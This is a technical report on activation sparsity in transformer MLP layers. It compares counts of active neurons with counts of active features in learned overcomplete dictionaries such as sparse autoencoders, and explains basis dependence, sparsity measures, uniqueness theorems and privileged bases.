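# Activation sparsity in the neuron basis and in a learned overcomplete dictionary

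## Neurons, activation vectors and dictionaries

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model processes text as short pieces, called tokens, and computes one such vector per token at every layer. Researchers call a layer's activations sparse when a few components account for the whole vector, but they use the term in two senses. In the first, the components are neurons, the individual numbers in the list, and the vector is sparse if most of them are at or near zero. In the second, the components are directions from a larger set, called a dictionary, learned from the trained network's activations, and the vector is sparse if it is close to a sum of a few of these directions. Both senses come up mostly in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its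 internal computations.

### Inside one MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer maintains a vector of fixed length called the residual stream. Each block of the model updates this vector by adding the output of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token separately. At any depth, the residual stream therefore equals the vector for the input token plus everything the layers so far have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

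In its older form, the MLP layer computes

h = σ(W_up x), m = W_down h

where x is the vector that enters from the residual stream and W_up and W_down are matrices of learned weights (constant terms left out). The up-projection W_up maps x to a longer list of numbers. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each of those numbers separately, which gives the hidden activation vector h. Each entry of h is one neuron. The down-projection W_down maps h back to the length of the residual stream, and the model adds the result, m, to the stream.

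Suppose a toy layer has two entries in the residual stream and four hidden neurons, and σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If x = (2, −1) and the rows of W_up are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products of the rows with x are 1, 3, −2 and −1. ReLU then gives h = (1, 3, 0, 0), so two neurons are on and two are off. The layer multiplies each neuron's column of W_down by that neuron's activation and adds the results. If the first two columns are (1, 0) and (1, −1), the output is 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (1, −1) = (4, −3). Adding this to x changes the residual stream to (6, −4).

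Only the entries of h are neurons. The 4 in the output combines contributions from both active neurons, and the 6 in the residual stream also includes whatever earlier layers added. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish these three places as MLP activations, MLP output and residual stream, and point out that earlier comparisons between "neurons" and learned dictionaries had used the MLP output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis, one that the architecture singles out, as the elementwise σ singles out the basis of h.

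Most recent models use a gated version of the layer:

m = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a single gated neuron has the activation a = σ(g)u, where g and u are its entries in W_gate x and W_up x. The most common variety of gated layer is SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) calls a standard component of open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. In SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, which is close to ReLU for large inputs but dips slightly below zero for negative ones. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2 it is about −5.7, and with g = −3 and u = 2 it is about −0.28.

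So a gated neuron can be strongly active with either sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtracts it in another. Which sign counts as positive is arbitrary, since flipping the sign of the neuron's weights in both W_up and W_down leaves the layer's behaviour unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign. The gate also takes small negative values, down to about −0.28, where a ReLU would output exactly zero. Because a SwiGLU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, counting active neurons in a modern model requires choosing a cutoff.

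### Bases, coordinates and dictionaries

A basis of a space is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weights are the vector's coordinates. In the usual basis of the plane, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) has coordinates 3 and 4. Another basis has directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which are also perpendicular and of length one. The same vector is 5 times the first of these plus 0 times the second, so its coordinates in this basis are 5 and 0. The vector itself is unchanged, and either pair of coordinates determines the other. The neurons of an MLP layer are the coordinates of its hidden activation vector in one particular basis, with one direction per neuron.

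A dictionary is a set of directions whose weighted sums rebuild activation vectors. It is overcomplete if it contains more directions than the space has dimensions. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) form an overcomplete dictionary for the plane. With this dictionary, the vector (3, 4) can be rebuilt from more than one list of weights, or code. The codes (3, 4, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (1.5, 2, 2.5) all work, as does (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) for every number t. The simplest measure of a code's sparsity is its L0, the number of nonzero entries, which is 2, 1 and 3 for the first three codes.

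With an overcomplete dictionary, the vector alone does not determine how many directions are active. A rule has to choose the code, and the rules in use favour codes with few nonzero entries. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a finished model's activations to reconstruct them from a few active dictionary directions. A related tool, the transcoder, uses a sparse dictionary to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Both only approximate their targets, whereas the neuron coordinates give the activation vector exactly and need no rule to choose them.

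### What "feature" refers to

Researchers use the word "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for the things in the world that a model represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, say this conflates a representation's vehicle with its content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction. The content is what the information is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers apply the word to single neurons, directions and nodes of circuits, and argues that the ambiguity reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any of them.

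In this report, an underlying feature is a property of the input that the model may represent, such as a passage being in French, whether or not any method has found it. A dictionary feature is one learned unit of an SAE or transcoder, with a fixed direction and an activation on each input. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* by calling the learned unit a "latent". The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also uses "latent", defining it as a feature of the SAE and not of the data.

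Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, used dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 units for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They chose both sizes, and neither is an estimate of how many properties the layer represents. Dictionary features also need not match the model's underlying features one to one, since an SAE may divide one underlying feature among several units or fold a general one into a more specific one. Even two dictionary features can be hard to compare with each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two of them can share a direction and never be active on the same input, or be active in perfect proportion while their directions are at right angles, in both cases with perfect reconstruction.

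Researchers became interested in dictionaries because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires that changing the neuron's activation affect the model's behaviour for each kind of input. Elhage and colleagues reported that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models. They studied a possible explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more underlying features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

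*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how superposition can work. Take two underlying features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and store both in a single number, the first minus the second. A reading of 1 means that only the first is present, and −1 means that only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and look absent. Superposition therefore causes few errors when the underlying features are rare. If each feature is present independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand.

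Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features stored at right angles, one on each of two neurons, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal and there are still only two features in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even without superposition.

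### Few units per input, or few inputs per unit

"Few neurons are on" means that, for a typical token, only a small share of an MLP layer's hidden activations are far from zero. "Few dictionary features are on" means that, for a typical token, the activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions.

Each claim is about what neuroscientists call population sparsity, the share of units that respond to a single input. Lifetime sparsity is a different property, which concerns how selectively a single unit responds across many inputs. A table of units by inputs, where 1 means on and 0 means off, shows the difference.

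| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Input 7 | Inputs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 of 7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 7 |
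| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 7 |
| Units on | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | |

Every input turns on just two of the eight units, and yet unit A is never off. A single formula can score both properties. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, a neuroscience paper, uses

S = (1 − (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)) / (1 − 1/n)

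which runs from 0 for perfectly even activity to 1 for activity concentrated in one place. If the rᵢ are the responses of n units to one input, S is population sparseness, and every column of the table scores 0.86. If they are one unit's responses to n inputs, S is lifetime sparseness. Unit A then scores 0 and each of the others scores 1.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) defines lifetime sparsity as the average fraction of samples on which a hidden neuron is inactive. Over all eight units, this is 75 percent. It necessarily equals the average share of units that are inactive per input, because both figures are the share of zeros in the same table. Neither average reveals that unit A is always active, which can only be seen by looking at the rows separately.

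Units like unit A occur in practice. Sun and colleagues note that although SAEs are trained to have few active units per token, a substantial fraction of their units are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. Some of these track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant nearly everywhere. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) used recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex to measure how strongly a population's responses to different stimuli correlate. They found average correlations of 0.59 to 0.98, whereas the average would be 0 if every stimulus activated a fresh random set of neurons. A population can therefore look sparse on each stimulus while much the same neurons account for most of the response each time. Because the correlations are between graded firing rates, they do not mean that the same cells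 were simply on throughout.

Activation sparsity is separate from weight sparsity, which *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) calls connection sparsity. A network can have few active units on every input and still have a connection between every pair of units in adjacent layers.

### Reading a model's internals

To explain a model's answer in terms of its internal computation, we have to choose the units of explanation. Arora and colleagues work on circuit tracing, which looks for a small set of internal units that together produce a given behaviour, partly in the hope of exposing reasoning steps that do not appear in the model's output. A person can inspect a circuit of a hundred units if each unit has a recognisable meaning.

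Neurons are already part of the model, their activations reproduce the layer exactly, and a researcher can follow them through training with no extra work. But if most of them are polysemantic, a short list of active neurons may explain very little. Dictionary features may have clearer meanings, and Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the field's move towards them largely to automated tests in which they scored as more interpretable than neurons. However, the dictionary has to be trained separately, and whatever it misses shows up as reconstruction error. The features may also reflect the structure of the dictionary more than that of the model.

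Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition, and would judge each by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On that view, neurons and dictionary features could both be useful, for different purposes. Shabalin and Piotrowski ask a factual question that this view leaves open, namely what a transcoder adds to circuit analysis beyond what the MLP's own neurons already offer.

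## Why sparsity depends on the chosen basis

Researchers compare neurons with dictionary features by counting active units. This count depends on both the activation vector and the directions used to represent it. The same vector can have a single nonzero coordinate in one basis and only nonzero coordinates in another.

### One vector in three bases

A vector with 1,024 coordinates, of which the first is 1 and the rest are 0, has a length of 1 and an L0 of 1. It can be rotated using a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. The smallest useful one has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Arranging four copies of a Hadamard matrix in a square, with the signs reversed in the bottom-right copy, makes one of twice the size, so nine doublings produce a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Each of its rows has length 32, so dividing the matrix by 32 turns it into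 a rotation, which changes a vector's coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. Multiplying the original vector by this rotation makes every coordinate 1/32, which raises its L0 from 1 to 1,024 while its length stays 1.

The rotated vector is the first column of the normalised matrix, whose 1,024 entries are all 1/32. Its squared length is 1,024 × (1/32)² = 1, as before. But L0 has gone from 1 to 1,024, and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) has gone from 1 to 32. Multiplying by the same matrix again restores the original vector with its single 1, because the matrix is its own inverse. Whether the vector is sparse therefore depends on which of the two bases we use to describe it.

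Engineers use the fact that sparsity depends on the basis when they compress images. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) explains that the JPEG format describes an image by cosine waves instead of pixels, which amounts to rotating the coordinate axes. Many of the new coordinates are close to zero, and the encoder can drop them with little effect on the image. Music with strong harmonics is also sparse in a basis of waves, but images with sharp edges are sparser in a basis of wavelets, which are short, localised oscillations.

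A random rotation usually has the opposite effect. It sends the single 1 to a vector that points in a random direction. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains what the coordinates of such a vector look like, using a standard method for generating one. The method draws each coordinate independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), then rescales the vector to length 1. This works because a cloud of independent Gaussian draws looks the same from every direction. The coordinates of a random direction are therefore Gaussian draws multiplied by a common factor. In our case, about two thirds of them lie between −1/32 and 1/32, the largest is about 0.1, and none is exactly zero.

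The same reasoning applies to a vector built from several features, each with its own random direction, because a sum of Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. A vector that is exactly the sum of five directions can therefore look like pure noise in the coordinates we use. Real activations behave this way too. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the kurtosis of a transformer's residual stream after a random rotation and found almost exactly the Gaussian value.

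### What the measures count

L0 has several rivals as a measure of sparsity. For coordinates c₁, …, c_N, two common ones are

L1/L2 = Σ|cᵢ| / √(Σcᵢ²)

kurtosis = N Σcᵢ⁴ / (Σcᵢ²)²

If k of a vector's N coordinates have equal nonzero magnitude and the rest are zero, its L1/L2 ratio is √k and its kurtosis is N/k. A sparse vector thus has a low L1/L2 ratio and a high kurtosis. Statisticians usually subtract the mean before computing kurtosis, but we don't here because sparsity depends on distance from zero. For zero-mean Gaussian coordinates, the kurtosis is 3.

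Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, recommend another measure, the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. With the absolute values sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (c₍ₖ₎ / Σc) × (N − k + ½) / N

It equals 0 when all coordinates have the same size and is close to 1 when only one coordinate is nonzero. The table gives all four measures for the vector in each of its three bases, and for another vector with one entry of 1 and 1,023 entries of 0.01.

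| Vector | L0 | L1/L2 | Kurtosis | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.999 |
| The same after the Hadamard rotation | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| The same after a random rotation | 1,024 | about 25.5 | about 3 | about 0.41 |
| One entry of 1, the rest 0.01 | 1,024 | 10.7 | 843 | 0.09 |

The four measures give consistent results for the first two rows but very different results for the last. By kurtosis, the last row is nearly as sparse as the single 1, while by L0 it is completely dense. By the Gini index, it is less sparse than random noise, because the small entries add up to 10.23 out of a total of 11.23. But the one large entry accounts for 91 percent of the squared length, and the Gini index of the squared entries would be 0.91.

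Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six requirements, most of them borrowed from work on wealth inequality, and only the Gini index met all six. Sparsity should fall when some amount is moved from a large entry to a smaller one, or when the same constant is added to every entry. It should stay the same when the vector is rescaled or a copy of the vector is appended to itself. It should rise when zeros are appended or when one entry grows without limit.

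The main weakness of L0 is that it ignores the size of entries. The lists (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both have three nonzero entries, although the second is more even, and slight noise can make every entry nonzero. A common fix is to count only entries above a cutoff, but then the count depends on scale. With a cutoff of 1.5, the list (0, 1, 3, 5) has two active entries, and the same list doubled has three. The cutoff for a SwiGLU layer therefore has to be set relative to the size of that layer's activations.

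The L1/L2 ratio does not depend on a vector's scale, but it is not adjusted for the number of coordinates. A vector with four equal nonzero entries has a ratio of 2 whether those are its only entries, which makes it as dense as possible, or it also has 1,020 zeros.

Kurtosis, in the form given here, takes the number of coordinates into account. Hurley and Rickard's version leaves out the factor N, so it fails their tests for duplication and appended zeros. The weakness of kurtosis is its fourth power, which lets the largest entries dominate. Going from (0.3, 1, 2) to (0.31, 0.99, 2) makes the list slightly more even, but the kurtosis rises from 1.969 to 1.976. Kurtosis also responds very unevenly to changes in the number of active units. Among 1,024 coordinates, with all active ones equal in size, halving the active ones from 1,024 to 512 raises it from 1 to 2, whereas going from two to one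 raises it from 512 to 1,024. A value of 3 doesn't prove that the coordinates are Gaussian, since a vector with 341 equal entries and 683 zeros also scores about 3.

### The uncertainty principle for two bases

A rotation can make a dense vector sparse, but for some pairs of bases no vector can be sparse in both. Donoho and Stark showed this in 1989 for signals written either as values at single moments in time or as sums of waves. They called it an uncertainty principle, after the one in physics, under which a particle's position and momentum cannot both be sharp. Donoho and Huo later extended it to other pairs of bases. Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, found a bound for any pair that is up to twice as strong as Donoho and Huo's.

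The bound applies to orthonormal bases, whose directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Its key quantity is the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between a direction of one basis and a direction of the other. If a nonzero vector has coordinates α in the first basis and β in the second, then

L0(α) × L0(β) ≥ 1/μ²

To prove this, suppose the vector has length 1, with k nonzero coordinates in the first basis and m in the second. Each coordinate in the second basis is a sum of k dot products, each at most μ in absolute value, weighted by the k nonzero coordinates in the first basis. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so their absolute values add up to at most √k, and no coordinate in the second basis can exceed μ√k in absolute value. The squares of the m nonzero coordinates must also add up to 1, so m × μ²k ≥ 1.

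For the standard basis and the Hadamard basis in 1,024 dimensions, every dot product is 1/32 or −1/32, so μ = 1/32 and 1/μ² = 1,024. A vector with a single 1 has an L0 count of 1 in the standard basis and 1,024 in the Hadamard basis, so the product of the counts equals the bound. No other pair of bases in this space could give a stricter bound. Elad and Bruckstein point out that the n² squared dot products between two bases of n directions add up to n, so at least one dot product must be 1/√n or larger in absolute value.

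A vector with ten active coordinates in one of these two bases needs at least 103 in the other, because the product of the two counts must be at least 1,024. Having 32 in both is just possible, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. The four-dimensional case can be checked by hand. There μ = 1/2, so the bound is 4, and the normalised Hadamard matrix turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 1, 0). Each vector has two active coordinates, so the product is exactly 4.

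A vector can be dense in both bases, and nearly all vectors are. If the two bases share a direction, μ is 1 and the bound rules nothing out, since the shared direction is 1-sparse in both. The bound is also a worst case. A random rotation in 1,024 dimensions typically has one dot product of about 5/32 among roughly a million, which lowers 1/μ² to roughly 40, even though the same rotation turns a vector with a single 1 into one with no zero coordinates.

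Real activations are seldom exactly zero, so the version in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery* (Riegler and Bölcskei, 2018) is more useful in practice. Suppose we keep P coordinates in one basis and Q in the other, and the parts we leave out have lengths of at most ε₁ and ε₂ times the length of the whole vector. Then P × Q must be at least (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)²/μ². If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.1, P × Q must still be at least 655 for the Hadamard pair, so 25 coordinates in each basis are not enough. If both are 0.5, the lower bound falls to zero.

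### Choosing among infinitely many codes

Some vectors are dense in each of two bases but sparse in the two combined. For example, adding a one-hot vector to a row of the normalised 1,024 × 1,024 Hadamard matrix gives a vector with 1,024 nonzero coordinates in each of the standard and Hadamard bases. In a dictionary that contains all 2,048 directions from both bases, the same vector has a code with two nonzero entries. Signal-processing researchers call these directions atoms. Elad and Bruckstein gave the possibility of much sparser codes as their reason for joining two bases.

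However, every vector then has infinitely many codes, as with the three-direction dictionary for the plane. For example, the vector with a single 1 is also the sum of 1,024 Hadamard atoms, each with weight 1/32. The natural choice is to count the nonzero weights in the sparsest code, but several codes could tie for sparsest, and finding one by trying out sets of atoms is infeasible for a large dictionary.

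A sufficiently sparse code escapes both problems. For a dictionary with atoms of length one, let μ now be the largest absolute dot product between any two different atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues review the theorem that a code with

L0 < (1 + 1/μ)/2

is the only code that sparse, and all others have more nonzero entries. To see why, suppose that p atoms with nonzero weights cancel out to zero, and look along the atom with the largest weight. Each of the other p − 1 atoms can offset at most a fraction μ of that weight, so (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, and p at least 1 + 1/μ. Now take two different codes for one vector and subtract one from the other. The difference is a combination that cancels out, so the two codes together have at least 1 + 1/μ nonzero entries. If one has fewer than half that number, the other has more than half.

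The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section has μ = 0.8, which gives a threshold of 1.125. The theorem therefore covers codes with a single nonzero entry, and (0, 0, 5) is the only such code for the vector (3, 4). For the joined standard and Hadamard bases, μ = 1/32 and the threshold is 16.5. Elad and Bruckstein's stronger result for pairs of bases covers codes with fewer than 32 nonzero entries. Under the general condition, two practical methods also find the sparsest code. One greedily adds one atom at a time, and the other minimises the L1 norm, which is also the penalty in many SAEs. Gribonval and Nielsen (2003) showed in *Highly sparse representations from dictionaries are unique and independent of the sparseness* that when a code is sparse enough, the choice of sparseness measure makes no difference.

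The theorem's uniqueness guarantee mostly does not cover dictionaries as large as those used in interpretability. Bruckstein and colleagues give the smallest coherence that m atoms in n dimensions can have as √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 16,384 atoms in 1,024 dimensions this is about 0.03, so even a dictionary that reached this minimum would have guaranteed uniqueness only up to 17 active atoms. A learned dictionary is unlikely to have coherence this low, and a single pair of near-duplicate atoms with a dot product of 0.9 lowers the guarantee to one active atom.

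Sparse codes are often unique and easy to find well beyond that limit. Bruckstein and colleagues generated a random dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions with μ = 0.424. The theorem covers only codes with one active atom in this dictionary, but both methods still recovered the sparsest code in tests with up to 26. For this kind of dictionary, any code with 50 or fewer nonzero entries is the sparsest.

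These experiments assume that we know the dictionary and reproduce the vector exactly. An SAE has to learn the dictionary, and it only approximates the vector. With an error of up to δ, the theorem guarantees only that sparse codes lie close together. If μ = 1/32 and one code has 8 active atoms, the sparsest code within the same error can differ from it by at most 2.7δ. With 16 active atoms, the limit rises to 11.3δ. For a vector of length 1 and an error of 0.1, that limit is greater than the vector's length.

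Dictionary learning can also fail when reconstruction is very good. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on synthetic 64-dimensional vectors, each a sum of a few out of 256 known directions. None of the SAEs recovered the full set of directions, although they rebuilt the data almost perfectly. Their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In one setting, the true codes had 8 active directions on average and the learned ones about 123. Since 64 independent directions are enough to rebuild any vector in 64 dimensions, accurate reconstruction with 123 is weak evidence that an SAE has found any structure. Plascencia tested only the plain SAE design with an L1 penalty and does not claim that recovery is impossible, but the results show that low reconstruction error alone does not single out the sparse code.

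### Sparsity, dictionary size and error

A low L0 is no better as evidence on its own. Suppose we build a dictionary with one atom for every activation vector in a dataset. Every vector then has a code with a single nonzero entry and no reconstruction error, whatever the network computes. This dictionary only copies the data. It does not break vectors into shared parts, and it can at best approximate a new input by the nearest vector it already contains. An empty code has an L0 of zero but reconstructs nothing. A statement about sparsity in a dictionary therefore needs to include L0, the number of atoms and the reconstruction error.

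*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) combines the first two by counting the bits needed to send a code to someone who already has the dictionary. Each active unit takes B bits for its activation and up to log₂ D bits for its identity, where D is the number of units in the dictionary. The total is at most L0 × (B + log₂ D). For an SAE trained on the language model GPT-2, with L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 coordinates of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. This comparison somewhat favours the SAE, since its code captures only 93 percent of the variance in the raw coordinates.

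As an extreme case, Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Identifying an atom takes about 1,999 bits and its activation takes 7, for a total of about 2,006. (They print 13,993, which is the product of the two numbers instead of their sum.) This code has an L0 of 1 but is longer than the one with an L0 of 65.

A dictionary restricted to vectors that occur in the data saves no bits once the dictionary itself is counted, because it grows with the data. With a million vectors, each code takes only 27 bits, but storing each vector in the dictionary at 7 bits per number takes 5,376 bits, as many as sending the vector itself. By contrast, the 25,000 atoms of the GPT-2 dictionary are stored once, in about 134 million bits, which is less than one bit per token over a billion tokens.

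Two codes with the same L0 can also differ in length. Specifying which 32 of 2,048 units are active takes about 234 bits, while specifying 32 of 16,384 takes about 330. The second dictionary is eight times as large, which adds close to three bits per active unit. If each activation value takes another 7 bits, 32 active units out of 2,048 take about as many bits as 26 out of 16,384. An SAE that grows from 2,048 to 16,384 units and lowers L0 from 32 to 28 therefore produces longer codes.

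Extra units can lower L0 without adding anything to the explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary with one unit for each can represent the combination by turning on both. Adding a third unit for "A and B together" replaces two active units with one on those inputs, so the average L0 always falls. If each feature is present on 10 percent of inputs, independently of the other, the third unit lowers the average L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the shortest average description from 0.94 to 0.95 bits. If each feature is still present on 10 percent of inputs but the two occur together on 9 percent, the third unit shortens the description from 0.94 to 0.60 bits and is worth adding.

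Ayonrinde and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The widest, sparsest SAEs had units that resembled whole digits from the dataset, much like the dictionary with one atom per data point. The narrowest, densest SAEs had units for small fragments. SAEs in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their units resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

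## What makes a basis privileged

Every nonzero vector is sparse in some basis, so a low count of active neurons is informative only if something about the network distinguishes the neuron basis from others. Researchers call such a basis privileged. Elhage and colleagues argue that without a privileged basis, it makes no sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable. They define the term by the architecture, but a basis could also be privileged for other reasons. Based on the architecture alone, all coordinates of the residual stream should be equivalent, yet in many trained transformers a few of them take values far larger than the rest. Most of the evidence suggests that the training algorithm causes this.

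### The symmetry test

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input, are the standard example of a basis that is not privileged. Multiply every embedding e by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights W that read the embeddings by the inverse of M. The two changes cancel:

(W M⁻¹)(M e) = W e

The model computes the same function as before, but with different numbers in its coordinates. For example, the embedding (3, 4) and the weights (2, 1) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The rotation that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) also turns the weights into (2, −1), and the result is still 2 × 5 − 1 × 0 = 10. The embedding has two active coordinates in the first version and one in the second, even though both versions give the same output for every input. If this works for every M, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary.

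An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately rules out most such changes. Suppose we multiply the inputs z of a ReLU layer by a matrix A. We can undo this after the ReLU only if some matrix B satisfies

ReLU(A z) = B ReLU(z)

for every z. The rotation above fails at z = (−1, 0). ReLU turns this z into (0, 0), so the right-hand side is zero whatever B is. But the rotation turns z into (−0.6, 0.8), and ReLU turns that into (0, 0.8).

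The same idea shows which matrices do work. If z has no positive entries, ReLU(z) is zero, so A z can have no positive entries either. A therefore has no negative entries, and B must equal A because ReLU leaves vectors without negative entries unchanged. Now suppose one row of A had two positive entries, a and b. For some t > 0, let z have 1 in the coordinate that a multiplies, −t in the one that b multiplies, and 0 elsewhere. In that row, the left-hand side is max(a − bt, 0) and the right-hand side is a. These differ, so each row of A can have at most one positive entry.

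The only changes left are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) derives the permitted matrices for a range of activation functions, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) gives the same result for ReLU.

### Gated neurons

A gated neuron has the activation a = σ(g)u. If we multiply its row of W_up by any nonzero number c, its activation becomes σ(g)cu, and dividing its column of W_down by c restores the original output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that this holds exactly for every input to a SwiGLU layer. The sign flip that Gerstner and Schütze describe is the case c = −1. A ReLU neuron's sign can't be flipped this way, because ReLU passes positive inputs and blocks negative ones.

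The gate can't be rescaled in this way. Doubling its input g multiplies Swish(g) by about 2.4 at g = 1 but by about 2.1 at g = 3, so no fixed change to W_down could compensate. Reordering the neurons still leaves the layer's output unchanged if the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down are reordered in the same way. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) derives this permutation symmetry and notes that the hidden units have no general rotation symmetry. The basis of a gated layer is therefore privileged, even though the sign and scale of each neuron are arbitrary.

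Multiplying a neuron's activation by a nonzero number and dividing its output weights by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. This rescaling never changes whether the activation is exactly zero, so the L0 of a ReLU layer is the same in all equivalent versions. But it can change the kurtosis, the L1/L2 ratio and the number of neurons above a fixed cutoff. In the toy layer with activations (1, 3, 0, 0), multiplying the second neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 gives (1, 30, 0, 0) and the same output. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's column in W_down gives a product that stays the same under rescaling. For a SwiGLU layer, a cutoff on this product is safer than one on the raw activation.

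### The test at four places in a transformer

The output of an MLP layer has no privileged basis of its own. W_down mixes all the neurons, and the model adds the result to the residual stream without any further operation on individual coordinates. If we rotate the residual stream, we can rotate the MLP output to match by multiplying W_down by the same rotation.

Every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices, which can absorb a change of basis. Normalisation restricts that change to a rotation. Before a layer reads the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size, usually the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation leaves this size unchanged, but a general invertible matrix does not. The same restriction applies to a transformer's token embeddings, which are the residual stream before the first layer.

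| Place | Changes that leave the function intact | Axes special by architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings read only by weight matrices | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Residual stream, including token embeddings | Any rotation | No |
| MLP output | Any rotation, shared with the residual stream | No |
| Hidden activations, ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | Yes |
| Hidden activations, SwiGLU | Reordering, nonzero rescaling of each neuron | Yes |

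The older LayerNorm is slightly less symmetric because it also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Folding the scales into the next weight matrix doesn't change the function the network computes, but during training they remain separate parameters, one per coordinate.

### Outliers in the residual stream

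Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times those of any other. If the residual stream had no preferred coordinates, the model's features would have arbitrary directions and be spread over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah set out to explain why the outliers Dettmers found lined up with the coordinate axes instead.

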